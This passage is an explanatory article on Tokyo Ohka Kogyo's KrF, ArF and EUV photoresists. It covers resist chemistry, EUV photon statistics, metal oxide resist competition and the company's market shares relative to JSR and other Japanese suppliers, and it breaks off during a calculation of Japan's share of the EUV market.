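# Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's KrF, ArF immersion and EUV photoresists and their market share

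## What photoresists does Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make, and what are they for?

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) is a chemical company based in Kawasaki, Japan. Its best-known product is photoresist, or resist, a light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits on silicon. The coating's solubility changes where light strikes it. TOK sells resists for all the light sources commonly used in chip factories, from mercury lamps to the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the densest layers of current processors. Its main competitors, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumitomo Chemical and Fujifilm, are also Japanese. TOK's rank among them varies by type of resist.

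### How a resist turns light into a circuit

A chipmaker builds a chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and shapes most of them by lithography, or printing with light. The photoresist used in this process arrives as a liquid made mainly of a photosensitive agent, a polymer and a solvent, according to TOK's annual integrated report, *統合レポート 2026* (2026).

A machine first coats the wafer by dropping liquid resist onto it and spinning it, which flings off the excess and leaves an even film. A short bake drives out the solvent. A scanner then projects the image of a photomask, a plate carrying the design of one layer, onto the film at reduced size. The exposed areas become easier or harder to dissolve. In most modern resists, the light releases an acid that causes this change during a second bake. A liquid developer then washes away the exposed areas of a positive resist or the unexposed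 areas of a negative one.

The remaining film works as a stencil. During etching, a reactive gas or liquid removes material below the film wherever the film doesn't cover it. The film is called a resist because it has to withstand the etching. A cleaning solution or plasma then strips it off, and normally none of it stays in the finished chip.

These steps produce one pattern in one layer. TOK's product page, *Semiconductor Manufacturing Field*, shows a simplified sequence in which the factory first uncovers areas of silicon, alters their electrical properties and covers them with an insulating film. It then coats, exposes, develops, etches and strips again to make the wiring. A processor has many levels of wiring above its transistors, with vertical connections between them, and each pattern needs its own mask and a fresh film of resist. An advanced chip therefore goes through the cycle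 dozens of times, and a serious fault in any round can ruin it.

### The Rayleigh equation

How fine a pattern a scanner can print depends mainly on its light and its optics. The Rayleigh equation gives the relation:

R = k1 × wavelength / NA

R is the smallest printable half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics bring to the wafer. It equals the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer, multiplied by the sine of half the cone's angle. k1 is a unitless factor covering everything else, including illumination, mask design and resist quality. Better engineering lowers k1, but it cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines printed in a single exposure.

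ArF resists take their name from the argon fluoride laser, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). In air NA cannot exceed 1, because a sine cannot. Immersion scanners get round this with a film of water between lens and wafer. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, and NA reaches 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28:

R = 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With an NA of 0.33 and a k1 of 0.32:

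R = 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

The wavelength falls by a factor of fourteen between the two cases, but the half-pitch falls only by a factor of three, mostly because the EUV scanner has a lower NA. Glass, water and air all absorb EUV light, so an EUV scanner uses mirrors in a vacuum, and these bring a much narrower cone of light to the wafer than an immersion lens does. Newer EUV scanners with an NA of 0.55 would reach a half-pitch of about 8 nm at the same k1.

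Before they had EUV, chipmakers got below 40 nm by dividing a dense pattern among several exposures, or by growing a thin film on the sides of each printed line so that one line became two. These methods add steps and cost, but they allow ArF immersion resists to be used for chip generations much finer than the equation alone would suggest.

### Why each light source has its own resist

A resist must absorb enough light to react, yet let enough through to expose the bottom of the film. A polymer that does both at one wavelength can fail at another. The carbon rings in a typical KrF resist (for the 248 nm light of krypton fluoride lasers) are nearly opaque at 193 nm, the ArF wavelength, so ArF resists need a different polymer. With EUV, the reaction starts differently because each photon carries enough energy to knock electrons out of molecules in the film. TOK designs each resist for its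 light source, then adjusts it to each customer's process.

The company sorts its main product lines as follows. "Process node" is the industry's term for a manufacturing generation. A node's name once matched a length on the chip, but for recent generations it no longer does.

| Resist | Wavelength | Main process nodes | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | below 10 nm | AI chips, newest smartphones, next-generation servers |
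| ArF | 193 nm | 10 nm to 130 nm | AI chips, smartphones, wearables, high-performance servers |
| KrF | 248 nm | 130 nm to 250 nm | smartphones, high-performance servers, games consoles |
| i-line | 365 nm | 250 nm to 350 nm | power chips, sensors, LEDs |

The node ranges are best read as the generations in which each light source prints the most demanding layers. In a chip below 10 nm, only the densest layers need EUV resist, chiefly those that form the transistors and the first levels of wiring. Wires become wider towards the top of the chip, and many of the openings through which a factory treats the silicon are also wide. A dry KrF scanner with an NA of 0.93 prints a half-pitch of about 75 nm at a k1 of 0.28, which is enough for many of these layers, and it costs far less to buy and run than an EUV machine. A chipmaker that moves to EUV therefore still buys KrF and ArF resists.

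### AI processors and stacked memory

Making processors for generative AI takes several types of photoresist. These products package a graphics processor (GPU) beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack consists of memory chips on top of a logic chip, with vertical connections through the silicon. TOK supplies EUV, ArF and KrF resists for the logic and the memory, and i-line resists for some of the chips.

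Chip assembly also requires resists, generally thicker ones. One kind shapes the bumps, which are tiny metal contacts between chips. Another defines the redistribution wiring that carries signals from a chip's contacts to other places in the package. TOK also sells the same customers other materials for handling wafers during stacking, such as adhesives that hold a wafer to a carrier plate. It says these stacking materials have helped make products such as twelve-chip memory stacks possible.

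3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and storage drives, requires a special type of KrF resist. Its memory cells are stacked in levels, and each level needs its own electrical contact, so the chipmaker cuts the edge of the stack into a staircase, with each level sticking out a little beyond the one above. The factory can make many stairs with a single coat of resist by etching down one step, trimming the edge of the resist back by the width of a stair, and etching again. Each trim also thins the film, so it must start out several micrometres thick, whereas an EUV film is only tens of nanometres thick. The stairs are wide enough to pattern with 248 nm light, and KrF resist is clear enough for that light to reach the bottom of a thick film.

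TOK develops thick KrF resists for this purpose and links them to a lower cost per byte as the number of levels grows. The newest stacks have more than 300 levels. The node column in the table above does not show this market, where KrF, an older wavelength, is used to make a current product.

### Product history

TOK began in 1936 as a maker of high-purity chemicals, and an early product was potassium hydroxide for coal miners' lamp batteries. It moved into chip materials in 1968 with OMR-81, a rubber-based negative resist and the first semiconductor resist made in Japan. TOK's *Corporate Profile* (2026) gives the dates of the later products. OMR-83, a synthetic-rubber resist, followed in 1971 and remained mainstream until 1979. The OFPR series of 1972 was the first Japanese positive resist for semiconductors. Positive resists mattered for finer work because rubber films swell in the developer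 and blur narrow lines. In 1975, TOK introduced NMD-3, a metal-free developer whose concentration became the usual one worldwide.

TOK introduced TDUR-P015, a positive resist for KrF laser light, in 1997 and describes it as the de facto standard of its type. The TARF-P series for ArF laser light followed in 2001, and the EUVR series for EUV light in 2018. Chipmakers adopted the EUVR series for full-scale mass production in 2019.

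Public information on TOK's ArF immersion resists is limited. The dated history has no entry for an immersion product after TARF-P, and TOK treats ArF as a single line in its table of light sources and market figures. It almost certainly sells immersion versions, because it offers resists for "all exposure machines" and its ArF range extends to the 10 nm node, which dry exposure cannot reach in practice. Outsiders cannot work out from these figures how ArF sales divide between dry and immersion products. The split matters for any comparison with competitors, because immersion resists have different requirements from dry ones. An immersion resist has to shed water cleanly as the wafer moves under the lens, and it must not leak its ingredients into the water.

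Resist makers have used PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorine compounds, to provide water repellence and other properties. Regulators, particularly in Europe, want to restrict these compounds. TOK has developed fluorine-free versions of existing g-line (the 436 nm light of the mercury lamp), i-line and KrF resists, and customers have begun to adopt some of them. TOK aims to match the current products' performance closely enough that chipmakers need not change their processes much.

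### Sales and investment

TOK's sales were ¥237.0 billion in 2025, up from ¥200.9 billion in 2024 and more than double the ¥102.8 billion that its *Corporate Profile* (2022) reports for 2019. The company had 2,132 employees at the end of 2025.

TOK's electronic functional materials segment, which includes photoresists as well as packaging and display materials, brought in 52.6% of sales in 2025. High-purity chemicals such as thinners, developers and surface modifiers made up 46.2%. TOK says g-line and i-line resists together account for a little under 10% of group sales. It treats these older resists and KrF resists as steady earners for which it has already made the main investments, and it spends more on developing EUV and ArF resists.

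Tokyo Ohka Kogyo made most of its 2025 sales outside Japan. Taiwan accounted for 36.1% of sales, China for 20.5%, Japan for 15.5%, South Korea for 12.9%, the United States for 10.1% and the rest of the world for 4.9%.

TOK's growth continued in the first quarter of 2026, when sales rose 23.6% from a year earlier to ¥67.1 billion and operating profit rose 53.8% to ¥15.1 billion, according to its results presentation, *決算説明資料* (2026). The company attributed the rise to demand related to generative AI, which outweighed weak smartphone demand. In May it still expected full-year sales of ¥261.0 billion. It has since raised its outlook for the second time this year and expects to meet its medium-term plan a year early, according to *シェアトップ／快進撃続く「東京応化工業」揺さぶるJSRの「MOR」* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine FACTA. The plan's sales target for 2027 is ¥295 billion. Reaching that in 2026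 would require growth of about 24%, roughly the first-quarter rate.

TOK's president, Noriaki Taneichi, credits much of the 2025 result to a strong market and a weak yen. Still, the company's sales grew by 17.9% that year, while the area of silicon wafers shipped worldwide grew by 5.8%. The chip market as a whole also grew faster than wafer area, and Taneichi takes this as a sign that advanced, high-value products are driving the market's growth.

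The plan for 2025 to 2027 sets aside ¥76 billion for plant and equipment, the most in the company's history, compared with ¥54.3 billion under the previous three-year plan. TOK names four large projects:

- Koriyama, in Japan, at ¥20 billion or more
- the Aso Kumamoto site, also in Japan, at about ¥13 billion
- Pyeongtaek, in South Korea, at about ¥12 billion
- a new inspection building at Incheon, in South Korea, at about ¥7 billion

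Together they come to at least ¥52 billion, though some of that may fall outside the three years, since construction of the Aso Kumamoto site finished in 2024. The Pyeongtaek plant is the most recently completed. TOK held the completion ceremony on 15 September 2026, and the plant cost KRW101 billion, or about $73 million (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*).

Taneichi wants the new facilities to match the quality of the existing ones from the start, which requires trained staff and proven production methods before the first shipment. The investments should provide enough capacity until 2030, but Taneichi thinks the company has to start discussing now what it will need after that.

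## How does a chemically amplified resist work, and why is EUV hard for it?

In a chemically amplified resist (CAR), light releases acid molecules, and each one changes the polymer at many points during the bake. The film therefore needs much less light than it would if each change required its own photon. KrF and ArF resists work this way, and so do most EUV resists. EUV is hard for these resists because so few photons reach the film that random variation visibly affects the printed pattern.

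### From exposure to development

Once the solvent has gone, the film is mostly polymer. Many of the polymer's units carry protecting groups, chemical caps that stop it from dissolving in the developer. The film also contains a photoacid generator (PAG), usually a salt, which breaks down on exposure and leaves a strong acid. A smaller amount of quencher, a base, neutralises acid.

Exposure alone barely changes how the film dissolves. It leaves an invisible pattern of acid, and the factory then heats the wafer, typically to between 90 and 140 °C for one or two minutes, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Chemistry and physics of the PEB process in a CA resist*. In an early resist of this kind the polymer was a hydroxystyrene, a chain with a benzene ring and a hydroxyl (OH) group on each unit. The cap was a group that chemists abbreviate to tBOC. During the bake the following reaction takes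 place:

polymer–O–tBOC + H⁺ → polymer–OH + isobutene + CO₂ + H⁺

The acid, H⁺, appears on both sides of the equation because the reaction does not consume it, so one acid may remove tens or hundreds of caps before the wafer cools. The isobutene and carbon dioxide mostly escape as gases.

Without its caps, the polymer is weakly acidic and dissolves in an alkaline developer, usually 2.38% tetramethylammonium hydroxide in water. The dissolution rate rises very steeply once enough caps are gone, so a gradual change in acid concentration at the edge of a line produces a fairly sharp wall of resist.

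An acid has to move to reach the next cap, and it can also move out of the exposed area. The typical distance it covers in one direction is

L = √(2Dt)

where D is the acid's diffusion coefficient in the hot film and t is the baking time. A length of several nanometres hardly matters for a 100 nm line, but it does for a 13 nm one.

The quencher limits this spread. Suppose exposure releases 10 units of acid in the middle of a bright area and stray light releases 2 units in the dark area beside it. With 3 units of quencher everywhere, 7 units of acid survive in the bright area and none in the dark one. This sharpens the edge, but the quencher also removes 30% of the acid the resist needs, so the scanner has to supply more light.

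### Origins at IBM

Hiroshi Ito, C. Grant Willson and Jean Fréchet developed the concept of the chemically amplified resist and the first example at IBM in 1980, according to SPIE's *Hiroshi Ito, resist co-inventor, dies after long illness* (2009). The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Chemical amplification photoresist* dates IBM's proposal to 1982. The team wanted a more sensitive resist because the deep-ultraviolet lamps available then gave little light at the wavelengths needed.

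Ito (2008), in *Rise of chemical amplification resists from laboratory curiosity to paradigm*, recalls that even people within IBM at first considered the idea a curiosity. IBM nevertheless used the tBOC resist as a negative resist to mass-produce one-megabit memory chips in the mid-1980s.

A problem with positive resists for 248 nm light then threatened the whole approach. If a wafer waited between exposure and bake, its pattern came out wrong. The IBM researchers found that small amounts of basic substances in the air were contaminating the surface of the film. Amplification made the damage worse, because a base molecule that neutralises one acid prevents all the reactions that the acid would have catalysed. Chemists developed more stable resists, and chip factories now filter these substances from the air and bake wafers soon after exposure.

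Other groups took up the same chemistry. *Resist Systems Utilizing Chemical Amplification* (1988) describes resists in which acids from onium salts, still a common class of PAG, remove protecting groups from hydroxystyrene polymers. These resists needed doses of about 15 to 150 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) and could print half-micrometre features. One reason the method spread, according to Semiconductor Digest, is that organic chemists know far more reactions that an acid or base can catalyse than reactions that light can drive directly. Resist designers can therefore change the polymer and its protecting groups to suit a new wavelength while still using chemical amplification.

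### Polymers for KrF, ArF and EUV

Hydroxystyrene works well in KrF resists because its hydroxyl groups make the polymer soluble in the developer and its carbon-rich benzene rings withstand etching. However, the rings also absorb 193 nm light.

ArF resists therefore use acrylate polymers, including methacrylates, in which the caps sit on carboxylic acid groups. Plain acrylates etch quickly, so chemists add cage-shaped hydrocarbon groups such as adamantane, which restore much of the carbon without absorbing at 193 nm. These groups repel water, so the polymer also needs more polar units, often lactones, to stick to the wafer and let the developer in.

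In immersion exposure, PAG and quencher that leak into the water can contaminate the lens, and their loss alters the top of the film. One remedy is to apply a separate topcoat over the resist. Another is to add a small amount of a fluorinated polymer to the resist, which rises to the surface during coating and forms a water-repellent skin. The second method saves the chipmaker a coating step but depends on the fluorine chemistry that regulators now want to restrict.

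EUV absorption depends mainly on which atoms the film contains and very little on how they bond. Benzene rings are therefore no longer a problem, so EUV resists can use hydroxystyrene again, often with acrylate units.

The way the acid forms is different, however. An ArF photon carries 6.4 electronvolts (eV) and can break up a PAG molecule directly. An EUV photon carries 92 eV, and it usually strikes the polymer, which makes up most of the film. Murashige (2023), in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, a study from the Japanese bank Mizuho, describes the sequence. The photon ionises the polymer and frees an electron, whose energy is

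electron energy = photon energy − ionisation energy

Freeing the electron takes around 10 eV, which leaves it with about 80 eV. It collides with other molecules and frees more electrons, losing energy each time. When a slow electron reaches a PAG, it triggers the release of an acid. One EUV photon can release several acids, but they form some distance from where the photon was absorbed, which adds to the blur from acid diffusion.

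### The photon count

Resist makers judge a resist by its resolution, line roughness and sensitivity (how small a dose of light it needs). Improving one tends to worsen another, which the industry calls the RLS trade-off. Counting photons explains much of this trade-off.

The number of photons arriving on each square nanometre is the dose divided by the energy of one photon. A dose of 30 mJ/cm² equals 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per nm², which gives:

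| Light | Energy per photon | Photons per nm² at 30 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| KrF | 5.0 eV | about 370 |
| ArF | 6.4 eV | about 290 |
| EUV | 92 eV | about 20 |

EUV delivers about one fourteenth as many photons as ArF at the same dose. Patel (2021), in *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out*, gives the same ratio for EUV compared with deep-ultraviolet light.

Most of these photons pass straight through the resist. An organic film 40 nm thick, with a typical absorption coefficient of 5 per micrometre, absorbs 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. For an area of 10 × 10 nm:

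100 nm² × 20.4 photons per nm² × 0.18 ≈ 370 absorbed photons

Photons arrive independently, so their count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Here that is about 19 photons, or 5% of the mean. ArF light prints larger features, so an area of 40 × 40 nm is a fairer comparison. With the same absorption, that area would take in about 84,000 photons, with a random variation of only 0.3%.

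These fluctuations move the boundary between soluble and insoluble resist in and out along the edge of a line, which makes the edge rough. Rare large fluctuations do more damage. In a positive resist, a contact hole that absorbs too few photons may stay closed, and too many photons between two holes may merge them. A single fault of either kind can disable a circuit. If a chip has ten billion contact holes, the one that absorbs the fewest photons can be expected to fall more than six standard deviations below the average, which in the example is about a third fewer photons than intended.

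The ingredients also add randomness. If the film has one PAG molecule per 10 nm³, a column 10 × 10 nm across and 40 nm deep holds about 400. Random placement makes this number vary by another 5%, and the two effects together come to about 7%. Murashige also names uneven mixing of PAG and polymer as a cause of poor resolution, and says this makes it very difficult for a manufacturer to keep quality within a statistically acceptable range over time.

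Doubling the dose to 60 mJ/cm² would raise the count to about 730 photons and cut its random variation to 3.7%, but each wafer would take longer to expose. Letting the acid diffuse further averages out the fluctuations and makes lines smoother, but increases blur. Adding more quencher reduces blur but requires a higher dose.

Engineers often summarise the trade-off in a single figure, the Z-factor:

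Z = (half-pitch)³ × (line roughness)² × dose

A better resist has a lower Z. If Z stays the same, shrinking the half-pitch from 16 nm to 13 nm without increasing roughness multiplies the required dose by (16/13)³, or 1.86. A process that needed 30 mJ/cm² would need 56. The formula is a rule of thumb and does not account for missing holes, but it shows why a chipmaker cannot simply use an existing resist for a finer pattern. EUV scanners cost well over $100 million each, and a higher dose means each one processes fewer wafers per hour.

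### How far can CARs go?

In 2023, Murashige wrote that roughness tolerable at the 3 nm generation might cause lines to touch or collapse at 2 nm, and cited a view that 2 nm was the limit for CARs. The industry seems to have reached at least 2 nm with CARs. TOK reports wider adoption of its EUV resists for the most advanced nodes in 2025, but does not specify their chemistry. NEDO's *N1.5向けMORの研究開発* describes a Japanese government-funded project at JSR that is developing a replacement for CARs for the generation after 2 nm.

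One way to extend CARs is to attach the PAG to the polymer chain. The PAG then cannot drift away from the polymer or gather in clumps, and the chipmaker can keep much of its existing process. But the PAG-bearing polymer may itself spread unevenly, so some randomness remains. It is also harder to make, because suppliers have to synthesise small batches under strict conditions, with a dedicated reaction vessel for each monomer and polymer to avoid contamination.

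The Japanese company Zeon has worked on a more radical change, a polymer whose main chain breaks into small pieces on exposure. The reaction needs no acid, so acid diffusion cannot blur the pattern. However, without acid there is no amplification, which makes high sensitivity harder to achieve.

### Metal oxide resists

A metal oxide resist (MOR) compensates for the shortage of photons by absorbing more of them. The metal is usually tin, which absorbs EUV light much better than carbon does. Assuming an absorption coefficient of 20 per micrometre, a 20 nm film would absorb about 33% of the light, compared with 10% for an organic film of the same thickness. EUV exposure makes the metal compounds link through oxygen atoms and harden, so MOR is a negative resist. The reaction happens close to where the photon lands. The hardened film also withstands etching well and can be thinner, which makes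 narrow lines less likely to topple.

Inpria, an American company that grew out of Oregon State University in 2007, developed a version that factories can spin onto the wafer as a liquid. JSR bought the company in 2021. Patel notes that this wet MOR can run on chipmakers' existing coating machines with an upgrade. Its drawbacks include metal residue, which can cause defects in later steps, and the liquid developer, which can pull fine lines over as it drains.

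The equipment maker Tokyo Electron, working with JSR, said in 2021 that a new bake cut the required dose by 38%. It had also reduced defects to 0.1 per square centimetre. That is still about 70 defects on a 300 mm wafer, and Patel noted that the 3 nm process, then still to come, would use EUV more than 20 times per wafer. These figures are five years old, but the NEDO project's goals still include higher sensitivity, lower roughness and fewer defects.

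Lam Research, an American equipment maker, introduced a dry version in 2020 with the scanner maker ASML and the Belgian research institute imec. Its machine deposits the resist from a vapour and develops it with gas. Because there is no liquid between the lines, surface tension cannot pull the lines together. The process also wastes less material than spin coating. Lam claimed that it could halve the dose. Patel found the results strong but objected that Lam had compared its upcoming product with tools already in factories. A chipmaker also has to install new machines for coating and development, and learn to get good yields from them.

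Murashige could not say in 2023 which type would become the standard. Dry resist has since made the clearest move into production. In January 2025, Lam announced that a leading memory manufacturer, which it did not name, had chosen Lam's Aether system as "production tool of record" for its most advanced DRAM, Semiconductor Digest reported. A tool of record is the machine on which a factory standardises a production step. Imec also qualified the dry resist for logic wiring with a pitch of 28 nm, printed in a single exposure, for the 2 nm generation and beyond, according to TechPowerUp's *Lam Research Establishes 28nm Pitch in High-Resolution Patterning Through Dry Photoresist Technology*. Imec is a research institute, so a chipmaker would still have to qualify the process in its own factory.

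Wet MOR is at an earlier stage of large-scale supply. JSR (2024) announced a plant in South Korea for the final production step and expected it to open in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *JSR to build first Taiwan photoresist plant* calls it the first production-scale MOR plant and lists Samsung Electronics and SK hynix as its customers. JSR was still building it on 9 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *三井化学、JSRを1兆8400億円で買収へ 政投銀と共同出資、27年度下期の完了目指す* (2026). TrendForce reports that the chemical company Adeka plans to make metal compounds for MOR in Japan, but no earlier than April 2028. Suppliers therefore appear to be preparing for growth late in the decade, and CARs probably still print most EUV layers.

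The developers of the wet and dry versions have since agreed to cooperate. JSR (2025) announced that it, Inpria and Lam would license each other's technology and work together, including on dry resist. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Entegris, Inc. and JSR Corporation Sign EUV Materials Cross-Licensing Deal* (2026) reports that JSR signed another cross-licensing deal in May 2026, this time with Entegris, an American supplier of purification and filtration technology. Purity matters particularly here because of the risk of metal contamination.

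### TOK and small-molecule resists

TOK also invested in MOR through Inpria, as did Samsung, Intel, TSMC and SK hynix, before JSR bought Inpria and gained control of the technology. A December 2026 FACTA headline presents JSR's MOR as a threat to TOK.

In February 2026, TOK invested an undisclosed sum in Irresistible Materials, a company in Birmingham, England, that is developing a different kind of EUV resist. Irresistible Materials and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (2026) describe the product, Multi-Trigger Resist, as a complement to chemically amplified resists (CAR) and metal oxide resists (MOR). It consists of molecules up to ten times smaller than the polymers in conventional resists. Smaller molecules should allow smoother edges because the developer removes material in finer pieces.

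The name refers to the reaction, which continues only where several activated molecules lie close together, as they do in a well-exposed area. The reaction stops where acids are sparse. This reduces the blur caused by stray acids in dark areas, which is part of what a quencher does.

Small molecules do not change the number of photons that reach the resist, so to lower both dose and roughness, as the partners intend, the resist would also have to absorb more light or use the absorbed light more efficiently. Irresistible Materials claims advantages over competing resists in absorption, sensitivity, roughness and defects, but the announcement contains no supporting measurements.

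The partners also want a formulation free of metals and PFAS. Leaving out metals would avoid the contamination risk of MOR. Irresistible Materials says it can adapt a formulation to a customer's needs within weeks. TOK is to provide the manufacturing capacity and customer relationships needed for high-volume production, but the partners have not given a date for it.

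## How large is the company's share of the KrF, ArF and EUV markets?

In 2025, TOK shipped about a third of the world's KrF resist, 29% of its EUV resist and 14% of its ArF resist. It ranked first in KrF and EUV and fourth in ArF. The table compares the 2025 shares that TOK published in August 2026 with the 2024 estimates in Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Integrated Report 2024* (2025).

| Resist | Share in 2025 | Rank in 2025 | Estimated share in 2024 | Rank in 2024 |
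|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 29.3% | 1st | 28.0% | 2nd |
| ArF | 14.4% | 4th | 15.9% | 4th |
| KrF | 33.3% | 1st | 32.4% | 1st |
| g/i-line | 25.3% | 1st | 22.7% | 1st |
| All semiconductor resists | 26.1% | 1st | 24.7% | 1st |

These shares are based on volume shipped. The figures for each resist type come from Fuji Chimera Research Institute, a Japanese market research firm. TOK calculated the overall shares from market research data.

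The 2026 report describes the 2025 figures as actual shipments, but on its website TOK labels its 2025 shares as projections. Even shares based on actual shipments are partly estimates. TOK knows what it shipped, but a research firm has to estimate the market total because resist makers rarely publish their volumes by type.

The ArF figure combines dry and immersion resists, so TOK's shares of the two could be quite different. If immersion resists made up 60% of ArF volume, for example, a combined share of 14.4% could come from 10% of immersion and 21% of dry, or from 18% of immersion and 9% of dry.

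### Changes since 2024

TOK gained share in every photoresist type except ArF. The changes are small, and some may reflect the difference between an estimate and a final count.

TOK moved from second place to first in EUV with a gain of 1.3 percentage points, so the previous leader, which TOK does not name, must have been only slightly ahead or have lost share. In August 2025, TOK's president, Taneichi, had already claimed the top share in resists for the world's finest chips, in the preface to the report that lists the company as second in EUV for 2024. Taneichi may have meant 2025, in which case the later figures support the claim.

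TOK's ArF share fell from 15.9% to 14.4%, so its shipments grew only if the ArF market expanded by more than about 10% (15.9 / 14.4 ≈ 1.10). The earlier report forecast ArF growth of 8.7% a year. If that figure refers to volume and proved correct for 2025, TOK shipped slightly less ArF resist than in 2024.

The main goal of TOK's plan for 2025 to 2027 is to have the largest global share in advanced resists. It now has the largest share in EUV, but is still behind three other suppliers in ArF.

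### Market size and growth

Chipmakers spent $3.081 billion on semiconductor photoresists in 2025, according to TOK's calculation from data collected by the industry association SEMI. TOK reports a 12.7% increase over 2024, but the 2024 figure in its previous report, $2.689 billion, would make the increase 14.6%. The 2024 figure was most likely revised later to about $2.73 billion.

Fuji Chimera expects EUV resists to grow much faster than the other types:

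| Resist | Forecast annual growth, 2025–2031 | Market in 2031 compared with 2025 | Previous forecast, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 28.2% | 4.4 times | 31.8% |
| ArF | 7.4% | 1.5 times | 8.7% |
| KrF | 6.1% | 1.4 times | 8.5% |
| g/i-line | 3.8% | 1.3 times | 5.2% |

The third column compounds the annual rate over six years. For EUV:

(1 + 0.282)⁶ ≈ 4.4

TOK does not specify whether the growth rates refer to volume or value, so the multiples could describe either litres or money.

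The new rates are lower than the previous ones for all four types, but Fuji Chimera may not expect a smaller market in 2030, because the new forecast starts a year later and from a larger base. Even so, changes in the annual rate have a large effect when compounded. At the earlier rate of 31.8%, the EUV market would grow to 5.2 times its size in six years.

If the rates do refer to volume, TOK could lose a good deal of EUV share and still sell far more EUV resist. With a constant 29.3% share, it would ship 4.4 times as much in 2031 as in 2025, and with only 20% it would ship three times as much. In ArF, where the market grows by only half, TOK would have to more than double its shipments to raise its share to 20% by 2031.

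### Volume share and value share

A litre of EUV resist costs many times as much as a litre of i-line resist, so a company that sells mostly older resists can lead by volume while a competitor with more expensive products leads by revenue.

As an example with invented prices, suppose that chipmakers buy 90 litres of KrF resist at $1,000 a litre and 10 litres of EUV resist at $10,000 a litre. They spend $190,000 in total. Two of their suppliers sell the following amounts:

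| Supplier | KrF sold | EUV sold | Volume share | Value share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 litres | 1 litre | 31% | 21% |
| B | 10 litres | 5 litres | 15% | 32% |

Supplier A ships twice as much as supplier B, but B's sales are worth 50% more than A's. Together they have 46% of the market by volume and 53% by value. Adding A's volume share to B's value share would give 63%, which overstates their combined share on either measure.

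Published shares from different sources have the same problem. They may also cover different years, or differ on whether to count resists for packaging and displays. Adding them together can give a total that doesn't correspond to any real market.

TOK's overall share of 26.1% is measured by volume. The company is strongest in KrF, where its thick resists for 3D NAND may add more to sales volume than to sales value.

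TOK's accounts give a rough upper limit for its value share. The segment that includes photoresists had sales of about ¥125 billion in 2025. At ¥150 to the dollar, that is $830 million:

$830 million / $3,081 million ≈ 27%

If TOK and SEMI define photoresists in the same way, TOK's true share by value must be lower, because the segment also includes packaging and display materials. If these made up a fifth of the segment's sales, TOK's share would be about 22%. Its share by value is probably somewhat smaller than its share by volume, but this estimate is too rough to confirm that.

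### JSR's claim to first place

JSR has the strongest competing claim to be the world's largest photoresist maker. It began in 1957 as a state-backed company to make synthetic rubber in Japan and started selling photoresists in 1979. It now offers i-line, KrF, ArF and EUV resists, including both chemically amplified and metal oxide EUV resists.

JSR had sales of ¥440.7 billion in the year to March 2026. Its digital solutions business, which makes materials for chips, displays and optics, accounted for 57.2% of that, or about ¥252 billion. That business alone is only slightly larger than TOK, but it sells too many products other than resists for its sales to give a useful upper limit for JSR's resist share.

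For several years, most published rankings put JSR first:

- In 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Core Material Competitiveness... Acquires Photoresist Leader 'JSR'* gave JSR nearly 30% of the global photoresist market.
- In April 2024, DIGITIMES cited a figure of 27% from the Japanese brokerage Nomura Securities and described TOK as a close competitor.
- In February 2025, The Japan Times (2025) still called JSR the largest maker.

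More recent accounts suggest that TOK leads. The journalist Hiroyuki Tamiya ranked it first, with 25% of all photoresists (田宮 (2025), in *世界シェア25％！ 東京応化工業が半導体｢EUVフォトレジスト｣で独走する理由*). In November 2026, Mitsui Chemicals described JSR as second in the world, 日本時事新聞 reported. Mitsui was presenting its planned purchase of JSR to investors and had strong reason to show JSR at its best, so this ranking is good evidence that another supplier, almost certainly TOK, is now ahead on at least one common measure.

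It is less clear whether TOK overtook JSR or was already ahead by volume. JSR may have led by value throughout the period, particularly if it sold more of the expensive ArF resists. Mitsui gave no percentage and did not specify whether its ranking was by volume or value, so the ranking does not resolve this.

JSR's lead over TOK in ArF is better supported. Tianyi Ma, an analyst at S&P Global, told Chemical Week in 2023 that JSR was the largest maker of leading-edge ArF resists, with a share of about 30%. TOK's ArF share in 2025 was about half that, at 14.4%. The comparison is only approximate because the figures are two years apart and "leading-edge" probably refers mainly to immersion resists, whereas TOK's figure also covers dry resists.

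### Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumitomo Chemical and Fujifilm

For the other three large Japanese suppliers, photoresist is one part of a much bigger business. Shin-Etsu Chemical is also the world's largest maker of silicon wafers and of PVC. Sumitomo Chemical makes products ranging from pesticides to plastics, and Fujifilm applied its experience with photographic film to chip materials.

TOK publishes only its own shares and ranks, without naming the companies above or below it. Still, the ranks set some limits on the others' shares in 2025, as long as the comparison stays with Fuji Chimera's volume figures:

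- In EUV, no other supplier can have more than 29.3%.
- In KrF, none can have more than 33.3%.
- In ArF, three suppliers must each have at least 14.4%, which gives them at least 43.2% together.

JSR is very likely one of the three ahead of TOK in ArF. The other two are probably among Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumitomo Chemical and Fujifilm, since few companies outside Japan sell resists on this scale. The limits do not determine how those three rank, and they may not hold for shares by value.

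### How much of the market do Japanese firms hold?

The most common figure for Japan's share is about 90%. DIGITIMES and 田宮 both give it as the five Japanese companies' combined share of the overall photoresist market. Their agreement supports the figure somewhat, although both may have taken it from the same earlier estimate.

A narrower claim is that three Japanese firms hold about 90% of the EUV market. It fits poorly with TOK's 2025 figures. TOK was the largest supplier with 29.3%, so the three largest together cannot have had more than:

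3 × 29.3% = 87.9%

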